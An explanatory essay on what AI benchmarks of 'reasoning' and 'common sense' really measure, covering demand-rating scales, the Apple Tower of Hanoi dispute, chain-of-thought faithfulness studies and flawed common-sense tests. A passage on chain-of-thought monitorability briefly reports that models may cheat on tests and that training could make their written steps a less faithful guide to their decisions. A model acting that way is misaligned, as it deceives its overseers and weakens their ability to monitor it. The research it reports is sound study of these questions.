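A single curve can account for the 14-billion-parameter model's different scores on the two halves of OlymMATH. Suppose a model has a reasoning ability of 3.2 and s is 2.4. It would succeed 95 per cent of the time at level 2, 62 per cent at level 3 and 13 per cent at level 4. The easy half of OlymMATH is mostly at level 3 for reasoning and the hard half mostly at level 4. The close match with the model's scores is partly luck, because the real halves mix several levels and make other demands, but the example shows that a large fall in score doesn't require a sudden loss of ability. A model with an ability of 1 or 6 would score about the same on both halves.

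To test whether the ratings predict results, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each of 15 models. Each program received the 18 ratings and the guessing figure for a question, and estimated the model's chance of answering correctly. They compared these programs with one that used a numerical summary of the question's words, and with a Llama model they trained on the full text of the questions. They scored the predictions by AUROC, which is the probability that a program gave a higher chance to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

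| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Summary of words | Trained Llama model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Questions from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

The demand ratings predict no better than the trained Llama model on familiar tasks, but they predict better on unfamiliar ones. In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues also compare them with simple ratings of difficulty and two older ways of classifying questions, one of them Bloom's taxonomy of learning goals. These alternatives and their combinations score between 0.558 and 0.711, against 0.747 for the demand ratings. (The table's caption describes this as a test on unfamiliar tasks, but the preprint's figures suggest that it was the harder test on unfamiliar benchmarks and that two captions in the supplement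 were swapped.) GPT-4o's rating of a question's difficulty from 1 to 5 scores 0.699, so the 18 scales predict only somewhat better than one crude rating.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research for general readers, gives a more impressive figure, about 88 per cent accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. This seems to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which comes from familiar tasks and is not the percentage of correct predictions.

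### What "reasoning" benchmarks require

In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues apply the scales to benchmarks that people have used to argue about reasoning. The table covers most of these benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Level of reasoning | What else makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | Mostly 1 | Very little |
| GSM8K | Low | Very little |
| MATH500 | Mostly 2–3 | Some knowledge of mathematics |
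| GPQA | Around 3 | Expert knowledge of science |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | Mostly 3–4 | Long and unusual questions |
| OlymMATH, easy half | Mostly 3, some 4 | Knowledge of mathematics |
| OlymMATH, hard half | Mostly 4, a few 5 | The same, with slightly longer and more unusual problems |
| USAMO 2025 | 4–5 | Knowledge of mathematics and long, unfamiliar proofs |

SVAMP consists of elementary word problems like GSM8K's, with the wording varied to catch programs that relied on crude rules. Early programs did badly. Researchers later cited high scores on both benchmarks as evidence that models could reason. The scores show that models can turn a short story into a calculation and carry out a few steps. But a model with a reasoning ability of 4 would get nearly everything right, as would one with an ability of 6, so the scores don't distinguish between them.

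GPQA has multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard to answer even with a search engine. Its highest ratings are for the knowledge it requires. GPQA Diamond, a harder subset, requires more knowledge but slightly less reasoning, with some questions moving from level 4 to level 3 for reasoning. A model may score higher on it just by knowing more chemistry.

USAMO 2025 consists of the six problems from that year's United States mathematical olympiad. The problems were new, so recall was unlikely. They required full proofs, which four expert judges graded with partial credit. Only one of the models tested scored above 20 per cent. Zhou and colleagues find that the problems do require a lot of reasoning, so the low scores here are good evidence of a limit on the models' reasoning. They don't show that the models cannot reason at all, as the example of the ten-year-olds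 illustrates.

### Six faulty inferences

Zhou and colleagues list six mistakes that people make with such benchmarks. One is to assume that a benchmark measures reasoning because its creators say so. GPQA is a slightly different case, because its developers presented it as a set of expert questions and the reasoning label came mostly from other people. According to Zhou and colleagues, Anthropic, for example, treated it as a reasoning test in its report on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Relying on the label is a jingle fallacy in both cases.

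GSM8K shows what is wrong with inferring strong reasoning from a high score. Zhou and colleagues use RIMO to show the problem with inferring a lack of reasoning from a low one. RIMO is a benchmark of olympiad problems, with one part that requires numerical answers and another that requires proofs. Models do worse on the proofs, and RIMO's developers attribute this to weaker mathematical reasoning. But the ratings for reasoning hardly differ between the two parts. The proofs also require much more skill in expressing an argument, and RIMO's developers grade them more strictly, stopping at the first mistake.

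People also infer better reasoning from longer "thinking", meaning more text before the answer. But some easy problems take a long time, such as adding up a supermarket receipt with 200 items. A similar mistake is to assume that a harder test must require more reasoning. A teacher can make an arithmetic test harder by putting ten sums in each question and giving a mark only if all ten are right. A pupil who gets 95 per cent of single sums right would then get only about 60 per cent of the questions right, though the sums are no harder. BIG-Bench Extra Hard is difficult partly because its questions are longer.

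Finally, people expect improvement on one reasoning benchmark to carry over to others. Zhou and colleagues reject this for GSM8K, SVAMP and MATH500 because those benchmarks require so little reasoning. The profiles are weaker evidence here, showing only that a gain on GSM8K could come from skills that don't help in an olympiad. To find out whether it does, one would have to train a model on elementary problems and see whether its olympiad score changes. Without such evidence, the inference is unjustified, though its conclusion may sometimes be true.

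### A test case: "The Illusion of Thinking"

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple wanted a test that models could not pass by reproducing published answers. The usual tests may have allowed this. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, people did better in 2025 than in 2024 but models did worse, perhaps because the 2024 questions were in their training data. The researchers therefore chose four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules.

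In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 discs take at least 31 moves and 10 take at least 1,023. In Checker Jumping, the solver swaps two sets of coloured pieces along a line. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

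"The Illusion of Thinking" compared two reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering, with similar models that answer more directly. The pairs were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode, and DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model had 25 attempts at each size of puzzle, and a simulator checked the moves. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds solved none of the large ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed completely, those models wrote less, although they were far below their limit of 64,000 tokens. Explaining the correct procedure to them didn't help.

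Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities for planning tasks". In the Nature supplement, Zhou and colleagues attribute to Shojaee and colleagues the much stronger claim "LLM cannot reason", though their own abstract refers only to "raising questions about their reasoning capabilities". The experiment supports the weaker claim, since the same models solved many of the smaller puzzles.

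The best-known reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), appeared within days. Lawsen credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The most damaging objection is that Shojaee and colleagues included River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat for three, and counted every one as a failure. The results on those puzzles therefore provide no evidence about reasoning.

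Lawsen also argues that models ran out of room to write the answer to the Tower of Hanoi. At about ten tokens a move, 64,000 tokens are enough for roughly 12 discs. That limit doesn't explain the results, because most models failed before nine discs, for which the list of moves takes only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models stopped before reaching the limit. Another user had recorded an output in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. This may account for some of the failures, but we can't tell how many from one example.

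Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen admits to running too few trials for firm conclusions. The result shows that the models could state the right procedure, but not that they worked it out, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and its solution appears in many textbooks. A novel puzzle would have been a better test of whether they could work out a procedure themselves.

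Zhou and colleagues conclude instead that the larger puzzles are harder mainly because they are longer. On their scales, the puzzles' reasoning demands stay at roughly levels 2 to 4, while volume varies much more. Their explanation is plausible. A solver that gets each move right 99 per cent of the time and never notices a mistake would complete the 5-disc puzzle 73 per cent of the time, the 7-disc puzzle 28 per cent, the 8-disc puzzle 8 per cent and the 10-disc puzzle almost never, even though it chooses each move equally well at every size. This would also explain why being given the procedure didn't help, if the models already knew it.

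The explanation does not account for the models writing less as the puzzles grew. The demand profiles also can't show that volume caused the failures, because atypicality and the demands on attention and comprehension vary widely too. More fundamentally, whether length is a distraction from reasoning depends on what "reasoning" means. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi requires only a trivial deduction, so if reasoning is valid deduction, larger puzzles hardly test it more than small ones. But if reasoning is multi-step problem solving, avoiding mistakes over a long chain of steps is part of the ability, and the models had a real weakness. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google who obtained similar results, told Quanta Magazine that an AI system should be able to apply a procedure reliably whether or not one calls that reasoning.

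Models have since become far better at long problems. Soon after the Apple paper appeared, reasoning models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt, and it could not have remembered the solution because nobody had found one. The successors to the models of early 2025 can therefore solve unfamiliar problems that take many difficult steps, whatever limited the earlier models. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that the Apple results came from a quirk of training and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have the problem. He may well be right, but he was not describing a repeat of the experiment, and he said it would be interesting to revisit the results. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks that the puzzles exposed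 a limit on how many steps models could follow, and that newer models have raised this limit unevenly.

### Do the scales measure reasoning?

The scales help to explain these disputes, but they are also measures, and three have "reasoning" in their names, so they need the same scrutiny as the benchmarks.

Because a language model did the rating, Zhou and colleagues checked GPT-4o's ratings on 900 questions, 50 for each scale. Three people rated each question and then discussed their larger disagreements until they settled them. Agreement between GPT-4o and the people averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect and researchers usually consider 0.7 good. The people's agreement with one another before the discussion averaged 0.83. However, all five people who took part had co-written the paper, so the check doesn't show that outsiders would understand the scales the same way.

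The index also stays high when raters disagree slightly. It compares the spread of the ratings with the spread expected if raters picked levels at random. On a scale with six levels, two raters who always differed by one level would still score 0.83. An average of 0.86 therefore shows that GPT-4o was usually close to the human consensus, but it is compatible with many differences of one level, which is about the difference in reasoning level between the two halves of OlymMATH. Random errors will largely cancel out over hundreds of questions, but errors will remain if GPT-4o consistently rates some kinds of question too high.

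In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues repeat GPT-4o's ratings with DeepSeek-V3, which agrees with the human consensus almost as well (0.83) and produces ratings that predict models' success about equally well. A much smaller Llama model does somewhat worse at both. So the results don't depend on one company's model, although models trained on similar text could make the same mistakes in judging how hard a question is.

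The levels are less exact than they look. As a rule of thumb, Zhou and colleagues wanted about one person in ten to be able to answer a question at level 2, one in a hundred at level 3, and so on. This is meant to make a 3 for logic comparable with a 3 for chemistry. But far more than one adult in ten can take 20 per cent off a $50 shirt, one of their examples for level 2. The order of the levels seems sensible, but they are probably not the same distance apart on every scale.

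The logical reasoning scale covers only deduction, which Zhou and colleagues define broadly enough to include following any procedure, so calculating a standard deviation counts as logical reasoning at level 1. Inductive reasoning and analogy come under another scale, "conceptualisation, learning and abstraction". That scale correlates strongly with the logical reasoning scale and with those for critical thinking and related skills, at more than 0.8 in two cases. This could be a jangle, where different names refer to the same thing. Zhou and colleagues reply that even with a correlation of 0.8, questions can be high on one scale and low on the other, and that such questions are merely rare in current benchmarks.

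Good predictions don't establish what the scales measure. Drew McDermott suggested that a programmer should call part of a program "G0034" instead of "UNDERSTAND", and then try to convince people that it implements part of understanding. Zhou and colleagues' logical reasoning scale would predict models' success just as well if it were called G0034. The scales also can't show how a model reached its answer. A rating describes what a question demands of someone who has to work out the answer, but a model that has already seen the answer doesn't need to work it out. The atypicality scale is meant to account for this, but it relies on a guess about how likely the question is to have appeared elsewhere.

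The scales may also not go high enough. Few of the 16,108 questions reached level 5, and the best of the 15 models, OpenAI's o1 from 2024, still answered many of those correctly. Microsoft concludes that AI systems can reason "only up to a point" and that the method identifies that point for each model. It would need harder questions to do this for the much stronger models of 2026. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of levels above 5. They also recommend writing questions that demand more reasoning while knowledge, length and familiarity stay the same. If a model's success fell steadily across such a set, that would be much better evidence that the scale measures reasoning and that the model was reaching the limit of its reasoning.

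## Reasoning and thinking as labels on the text a model writes

The tests in the previous section mostly score the final answer. Many models also write a long text before they answer, which people call the model's "reasoning" or "thinking". People now use these words to name the models too. The words first described what the text looks like, but readers can easily take them as evidence of how a model reaches its answers.

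### From a prompt to a product

Much of this vocabulary comes from a paper by Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google (2022). *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* defined a chain of thought as the "intermediate natural language reasoning steps that lead to the final output". The team gave models eight arithmetic problems with worked solutions, followed by a new problem, and the models wrote out their own working. The largest models solved more than twice as many GSM8K problems this way. Small models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly.

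Wei and colleagues acknowledged that the text resembled an ordinary worked solution, but they called it a "chain of thought" because it mimics a step-by-step thought process. They left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'", although their title uses the word without quotation marks. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) traces the terms from that paper to the technical reports on GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, and then to an "enable thinking" switch for the Qwen3 models.

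By then, developers were training models to write such text without any worked examples in the prompt. They often start by training a model on long worked solutions, and then use reinforcement learning. The model receives a problem with a checkable answer and makes several attempts, each with a long text and an answer. A program checks the answers, and training makes the texts that ended in correct answers more likely. This procedure usually doesn't reward the steps themselves, so an attempt with two mistakes that cancel out gets the same reward as one with no mistakes.

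*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes this training as a way to turn "non-reasoning base models into reasoning models". Here "reasoning" refers to a kind of training and the output it produces, so a base model counts as "non-reasoning" no matter how many problems it solves.

Companies sell the result under similar names. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists "extended thinking" and "adaptive thinking" from Anthropic, a "thinking mode" from Google and "reasoning models" from OpenAI. Companies differ in how much of the text they show users. OpenAI provides a summary and a count of the hidden tokens, while some Anthropic models omit the text by default.

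Even people in the industry sometimes describe a summary of a model's text as the text itself. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the company had released the chain of thought behind its 2026 solution to a famous mathematical problem, and that anyone could look at it. The company had released a "rewritten summary", which two human experts produced with the help of another OpenAI model.

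### Three claims in one label

Calling a model's text "reasoning" suggests that writing it improves the model's answers, that it records the computation that produced them, and that it is itself reasoning. Any of these claims could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

Researchers can test whether writing the text improves answers by giving a model the same problems with and without it, and even critics of the label accept that the text often helps. Wei and colleagues ran this comparison and also tried two variations. In one, the model wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, and in the other it wrote the steps after the answer. Both did about as well as answering directly, so the benefit didn't come just from writing more symbols or from accessing relevant knowledge.

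A 2024 New York University study, described in Quanta Magazine, found that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought. This may be compatible with Wei and colleagues' result, because they only prompted their models to write dots, and a model may need training before it can use them.

Showing that the text records the computation is harder. A researcher can change a step and see whether the answer changes to match. Suppose a model writes that 12 boxes of 4 pens make 48 pens, and that 2 loose pens bring the total to 50. If the researcher changes the 48 to 58 before the model adds the loose pens, a model that relies on that line should answer 60. If it still answers 50, it probably didn't get the answer from that line.

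Text can also affect the answer without meaning what it appears to mean. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes "reasoning tokens", the symbols that carry information from one round of computation to the next, from "reasoning text", the same symbols as an English reader understands them. Similarly, a knot in a handkerchief can remind the person who tied it of a dentist's appointment, but nobody else could learn about the appointment by looking at the knot.

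"Reasoning" can refer to an argument on the page or to an activity. In the first sense, the text is reasoning if each step follows from the earlier ones and the answer follows from the steps, which a reader can check. A textbook proof passes this test even if the mathematician who wrote it found the result by a much messier route. In the second sense, the steps must also have guided the model to its answer.

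### Models trained on the wrong steps

It is hard to check pages of rambling English, so Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, chose a problem where a program can check every step. Their models had to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. The steps came from A*, a standard search algorithm, which explores next whichever square has the lowest value of

f = g + h

where g is the number of moves from the start and h is an estimate of the number still to go. Here h is the horizontal distance to the goal plus the vertical distance, ignoring walls. A square 5 moves from the start, 3 columns and 4 rows from the goal, has an f of 5 + 7 = 12. The algorithm's trace is a list of the squares it considers and explores, with their costs.

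Valmeekam and colleagues trained language models of about 380 million parameters from scratch, each on 500,000 mazes. One model learned from the mazes and their correct paths alone. Another also learned from the correct A* traces. A third learned from shuffled traces, so each maze came with its own correct path but the steps for a different maze. The researchers later repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, a model of about 8 billion parameters already trained on ordinary text. This time they used 50,000 mazes and wrote the steps in English sentences.

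The table gives the percentage of new mazes that each model solved, with a column for each method used to generate them. All these models trained on mazes generated by Wilson's algorithm. The first three methods in the table produce mazes without loops, and the last two produce cave-like layouts that can have loops.

| Model and training | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer |
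|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small, paths only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Small, correct steps | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Small, swapped steps | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, paths only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, correct steps | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, swapped steps | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

For the small models, irrelevant steps helped about as much as correct ones. The model trained with swapped steps never wrote a valid trace for the maze it was given, but it solved 83.3 per cent of the Wilson mazes. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths raised this to 99.5 per cent, but the model still wrote no valid traces. In another set of small models, which trained on Searchformer mazes, those trained with swapped steps solved 89.1 per cent of new Searchformer mazes, compared with 56.2 per cent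 for those trained with correct steps.

Valmeekam and colleagues also tried mixing correct and swapped traces. Accuracy fell as the share of swapped traces grew, then recovered as they became the majority. They suggest that accuracy depends more on whether the traces are consistent than on whether they are correct. This is plausible, since a model can learn to ignore steps that are always irrelevant but has more trouble with steps that are only sometimes relevant. Consistency doesn't explain why irrelevant steps work better than no steps.

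These results show that small models can benefit from steps even when the steps are irrelevant, but not that a model trained on correct steps makes no use of them.

The small model that learned correct steps often wrote them correctly. On Wilson mazes, 97.7 per cent of its correct paths came after a fully valid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues write of a "pronounced lack of correlation" between valid traces and correct answers, which is too strong for mazes like those in training. The connection was weaker in a separate test with problems longer than any in training, where only about half of the correct paths came after a valid trace. Reinforcement learning could also weaken the connection. For the model trained on correct Searchformer steps, it raised accuracy from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent but lowered the share of correct paths that came after a valid trace from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent.

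The experiments are also evidence against treating the length of the text as a measure of effort, as the word "thinking" encourages readers to do. When the small model trained on correct Wilson steps worked on new Wilson mazes, its traces were longer for the mazes where A* needed more steps, with a rank correlation of 0.98. On Searchformer mazes the correlation was 0.02. The model solved only 5 of 100 grids where the start and goal lay in open space, and it often wrote until it reached the length limit.

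### From small models to large ones

The results for Qwen3-8B are quite different. Swapped steps did no better than no steps on four of the five kinds of maze, and much worse on the Drunkard's walk mazes. Correct steps did best on four of the five. The depth-first mazes are the most informative, because there was plenty of room for improvement and correct steps raised the score from 78.2 to 99.3 per cent.

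Valmeekam and colleagues call these results largely consistent with those for the small models. They note that training on swapped steps greatly improved on the original model, which solved only 1.3 per cent of the Wilson mazes. But training on the paths alone produced the same improvement, so it can't be attributed to the swapped steps. The researchers acknowledge that Qwen3-8B may have encountered maze problems before and needed only to learn the answer format.

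*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), a companion study of question answering, gives the sceptics more support. It tested Llama and Qwen models that had also been trained on ordinary text first. After training on correct steps, a Llama model with about a billion parameters wrote correct steps and then gave a wrong answer in up to 95 per cent of samples from one set of questions, but in only about 5 per cent from another. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) add in *Position* that training on incorrect steps led to more correct answers than training on correct ones.

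The effect also occurs beyond tiny models and mazes, but it isn't universal. All these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and most trained them to imitate steps that someone else had prepared. A large model that practises on mathematics problems writes its own steps, which may become useful to it in ways that prepared steps are not. Every researcher who spoke to Quanta Magazine accepted that negative findings about small, open models may not hold for the latest commercial ones.

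### Which steps affect the answer

In a 2025 study, researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, examined more directly what drives the answers of leading open reasoning models. According to Quanta Magazine, between 30 and 60 per cent of the reasoning steps had "minimal causal impact" on the models' answers to mathematics questions. Removing half of the steps hardly reduced accuracy.

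This is good evidence against treating the text as a line-by-line record of the computation. It doesn't show that the text as a whole is irrelevant, because the remaining steps had more than a minimal effect. A step with no effect may also have had a purpose. If someone adds up a bill twice and gets the same total, the second sum changes nothing, but it could have caught a mistake in the first.

Kambhampati and colleagues nevertheless want researchers to stop calling the text "reasoning" or "thinking". They object, for example, to the "aha moment" that DeepSeek reported, when its model wrote "aha" partway through a problem as though it had suddenly realised something. They argue that the model has no internal state that could change this way, and that the only difference when it computes the next token is that the text now includes "aha".

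That is a good reason not to infer a human experience from the word, but it also suggests that the text matters. If the model carries its work forward only through what it has written, the text must hold any intermediate results it will need later, though not always in a form people can read.

### The case for taking the text seriously

Writing out steps can be necessary to reach an answer. To multiply 347 by 28, for example, most people write down 6,940 and 2,776 and then add them to get 9,716. They could leave out a sentence explaining that they are multiplying by 20 first, but they would struggle without the two numbers. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports a similar pattern in language models. Removing everything except numbers and symbols from the steps had little effect on accuracy, and the paper concludes that the text mainly stores intermediate results.

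This could explain why a model can do without many of the words and still need the text. It also fits Wei and colleagues' finding that written steps helped most on complicated problems and made little difference, or even did harm, on single-step problems.

In large models, the steps and the answers can also agree closely. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought from a 137-billion-parameter model that ended in correct answers on GSM8K, and found that 48 were logically and mathematically sound. In 50 that ended in wrong answers, they found errors ranging from calculation slips to serious misunderstandings. This is what one would expect if the steps produced the answers, but it doesn't prove that they did, because a model could in principle arrive at an answer first and then write steps to fit.

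Readers can check the steps a model writes, whether or not those steps record its computation. If every line of a proof is valid, its conclusion is true, however the model found it. But this only helps readers who are able to check. Kambhampati and colleagues describe an experiment with people who could not verify the answers. Those who saw the model's text, or a summary of it, were more likely to accept wrong answers than those who saw only the answer.

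Checking a model's conduct, unlike checking its answer, requires text that reflects at least some of what drives its behaviour, because a valid argument for the answer may reveal nothing about whether the model is, say, cheating on a test. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* calls the text a model's "internal reasoning", which assumes that it does reflect this. But the company also reports that reading the text can be far more effective for catching misbehaviour than looking only at actions and outputs, which would be hard to explain if the text had nothing to do with what the model does.

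Researchers who want to rely on the text also need to know whether people can follow it and whether anything is missing. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a measure for each, called legibility and coverage. Neither measure shows that the text reflects the model's actual reasoning, since a model can write a clear and complete argument that it didn't use.

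The text may also become less informative. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that more reinforcement learning could make it less readable, and that rewarding a model for steps that look acceptable could make them a less faithful guide to its decisions. An early version of DeepSeek's R1 mixed English and Chinese in its steps, and according to Kambhampati and colleagues, further training to make them readable lowered the model's accuracy.

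A model may also need to write less as it improves. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that are better at predicting text before any further training are also better at solving problems without written steps. A model that writes no steps may therefore still be reasoning.

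## Common sense

People rarely write out steps when they use common sense, and often don't notice taking any. The phrase also has several meanings, so a test of "common sense" may measure only one of them, though its name implies all.

### Four things called common sense

Common sense can mean knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as that ice melts. *Episodic Reasoning for Vision-Based Human Action Recognition* quotes the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, who described it as what an encyclopedia would assume its readers already know. It can also mean an intuitive grasp of how objects and people behave, which lets someone tell that a stack of plates is about to fall or that a guest wants to leave. In everyday speech it often means sound judgement, as *Common sense may depend on one's point of view* (2024) notes. Social scientists use it for beliefs that people share and expect others to share.

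People call several different abilities common sense, and it is a jingle fallacy to infer one from another just because they share that name. Suppose someone is taking a birthday cake to a party on a hot day and wants to stop for a swim on the way. A program could know that icing melts and still advise leaving the cake in the parked car, which is poor judgement. A small child may not know how hot a parked car gets, but can see that the cake will slide if somebody tilts the box. A visitor from abroad might deliver the cake intact and then cut it before anyone has sung, because they don't share the other guests' belief about what comes first.

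### How a Winograd schema works

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of whether programs understand ordinary sentences. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, gives the details. Its first example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The program has to say what is too big. The answer is the trophy, but if "small" replaces "big", the answer is the suitcase. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences like this that differ by only a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. It is named after Terry Winograd, who used such a pair in a 1972 thesis.

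The test includes only one sentence from each pair, picked at random. A program that ignores the word that changes, for example by always choosing the first object in the sentence, should therefore be right about half the time. Levesque and colleagues also ruled out pairs with easy clues. They rejected a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant, since pills can't be pregnant, and another about a racing car passing a school bus, because "racing car" and "fast" often occur together.

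They thought that, with these precautions, statistics about words would hardly help. A program would have to work out that something failed to fit, and which of the two objects was the cause. They argued that "using what we know is the only explanation that makes sense" of how people answer. That may well be true of people, but applying it to programs also requires assuming that no other method works, and this assumption turned out to be the weak point of the argument.

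### How language models solved the schemas

The only formal contest, held in 2016, used 60 similar pronoun questions. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best of six programs got 58 per cent right and the others did no better than guessing. In May 2019 a language model with extra training on pronoun questions scored 72.5 per cent on a standard set of 273 schema sentences, and by November another had reached 90.1 per cent. GPT-3 scored 88.3 per cent in 2020 without such training. In one study, people scored 92 per cent on 143 of the schemas.

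Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *WinoWhat*, describe a common way to get an answer from a language model. The researcher replaces the pronoun with each candidate in turn and adds up the log probabilities of the words that follow:

score(candidate) = log P(next word) + log P(word after that) + …

Each probability depends on all the earlier words, including the candidate. If the model gives "is too small" a probability of 0.02 after "because the suitcase" and 0.005 after "because the trophy", it answers "the suitcase". To do this reliably, the model must have learned something from its training text that distinguishes the two cases. The score doesn't show whether it learned a general fact about containers or a much narrower pattern in how people write.

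Some of the sentences were easier than their creators had intended. Kocijan and colleagues report that 37 of the 273 contain a simple clue; for example, people repair roofs more often than trees. These clues can't be the main explanation for high scores, because a program that got those 37 right and guessed the rest would score only about 57 per cent. Leaked questions may have mattered more. Gevers and colleagues note that one public collection of training text contains 58 per cent of the schemas. When another team corrected for leaks, leftover clues and lenient scoring, existing models performed significantly worse.

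Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the Winograd schemas' creators, Davis and Morgenstern, concluded that success on the schemas doesn't show an ability to reason with common sense. The creators had assumed that a machine must solve the problem the way they thought people did. The schemas also leave out a great deal. They hardly touch on ethics or on crafts such as knitting, and only one concerns what people know about other people's beliefs. The creators had also decided not to ask for explanations, because they had no clear way to mark them, which made a high score less convincing.

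Others had made the creators' objection before a machine succeeded at the challenge, which counts against the suspicion that the creators changed their standard afterwards. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that the challenge would produce clever techniques for this one type of sentence, without any understanding. Kocijan and colleagues also drew a fairly modest conclusion. They found little evidence that the models of the time could reason consistently with common sense, which is different from finding evidence that they couldn't. If a machine reaches the right answer by an unfamiliar method, the method alone is no reason to say that it lacks common sense in the result sense.

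### Bigger tests with faulty questions

WinoGrande was meant to be a harder and much larger version of the test. Online workers wrote about 44,000 sentences, and a program removed many that other programs could solve from superficial clues. Within about two years a model had scored 91 per cent, against 94 per cent for people. The sentences were supposed to come in pairs to keep the questions fair, but the filter often removed only one of a pair, so more than half of the remaining questions had no partner. Some questions also contained their own answers, such as one that asks whether square tablecloths could not cover round tables because the tables or the tablecloths "were square".

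Gevers and colleagues checked 1,267 WinoGrande questions, discarded 82 as invalid, and reworded the rest so that the missing word came at the end. All the models they tested did worse on the reworded questions. The largest Llama 2 model, for example, fell from 78 to 70 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The researchers take this to mean that WinoGrande makes models look better than they are. That may be part of the explanation, but the rewording also changed the scoring, which now used the probability of the missing word itself instead of the words after it. This change alone could lower a model's score.

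HellaSwag is a benchmark in which a model chooses the most sensible of four endings to a short description of an activity. An early GPT model wrote the wrong endings, often badly. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) used a newer model to look for faults in all 10,042 public test questions, and compared a sample of its judgements with human annotators'. They found absurd wrong endings in 85 per cent of the questions, such as one recommending "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl" car seats. Eight per cent of the questions had more than one acceptable answer.

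When the researchers deleted the description and left only the endings, about 68 per cent of the models' choices stayed the same. The description still helped. Their results imply that the accuracy of one 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen 2.5, fell from about 92 to 70 per cent without it. But guessing would give only 25 per cent, so the model could answer most questions correctly from the endings alone.

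Newer tests can have the same weakness. Global PIQA, from 2025, covers everyday physical tasks in more than 100 languages. On the English questions, which have two options each, Gemma 3 12B scored 85 per cent with the question and 80 per cent without it. So even a careful rewrite of an older benchmark, with far fewer grammatical mistakes, can still have guessable answers. Gemma 3 12B is a small model by 2026 standards, and its score doesn't show what the leading models know about the physical world.

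Ernest Davis, one of the schemas' creators, surveyed more than 100 common-sense benchmarks in 2023 and, according to Chizhov and colleagues, found quality problems throughout. Kocijan and colleagues count 157 benchmarks in a collection that Davis maintains. They note that only one of the 48 "common sense" tasks in BIG-Bench, and none of 56 other text benchmarks in the collection, lets a model answer in its own words. Estimates of the share of faulty questions vary with the benchmark and the strictness of the checker. Gevers and colleagues rejected about 6 per cent of the WinoGrande questions they read, while an earlier check of 300 HellaSwag questions found errors in 36 per cent.

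### How much common sense people share

Careful editing can fix bad grammar and absurd options, but it can't make people agree. Whiting and Watts (2024), in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, measured how far people agree on claims that someone had presented as obvious. They collected 4,407 claims by asking people directly and by drawing on AI databases, news articles, political campaign emails and proverbs. They gave 2,046 online workers 50 random claims each and asked whether they agreed with each claim and whether they thought most other people would.

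The slides in Liu (2024), *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, set out the formulas. If a share p of people agree with a claim, then

consensus = 2 × |p − ½|

commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)

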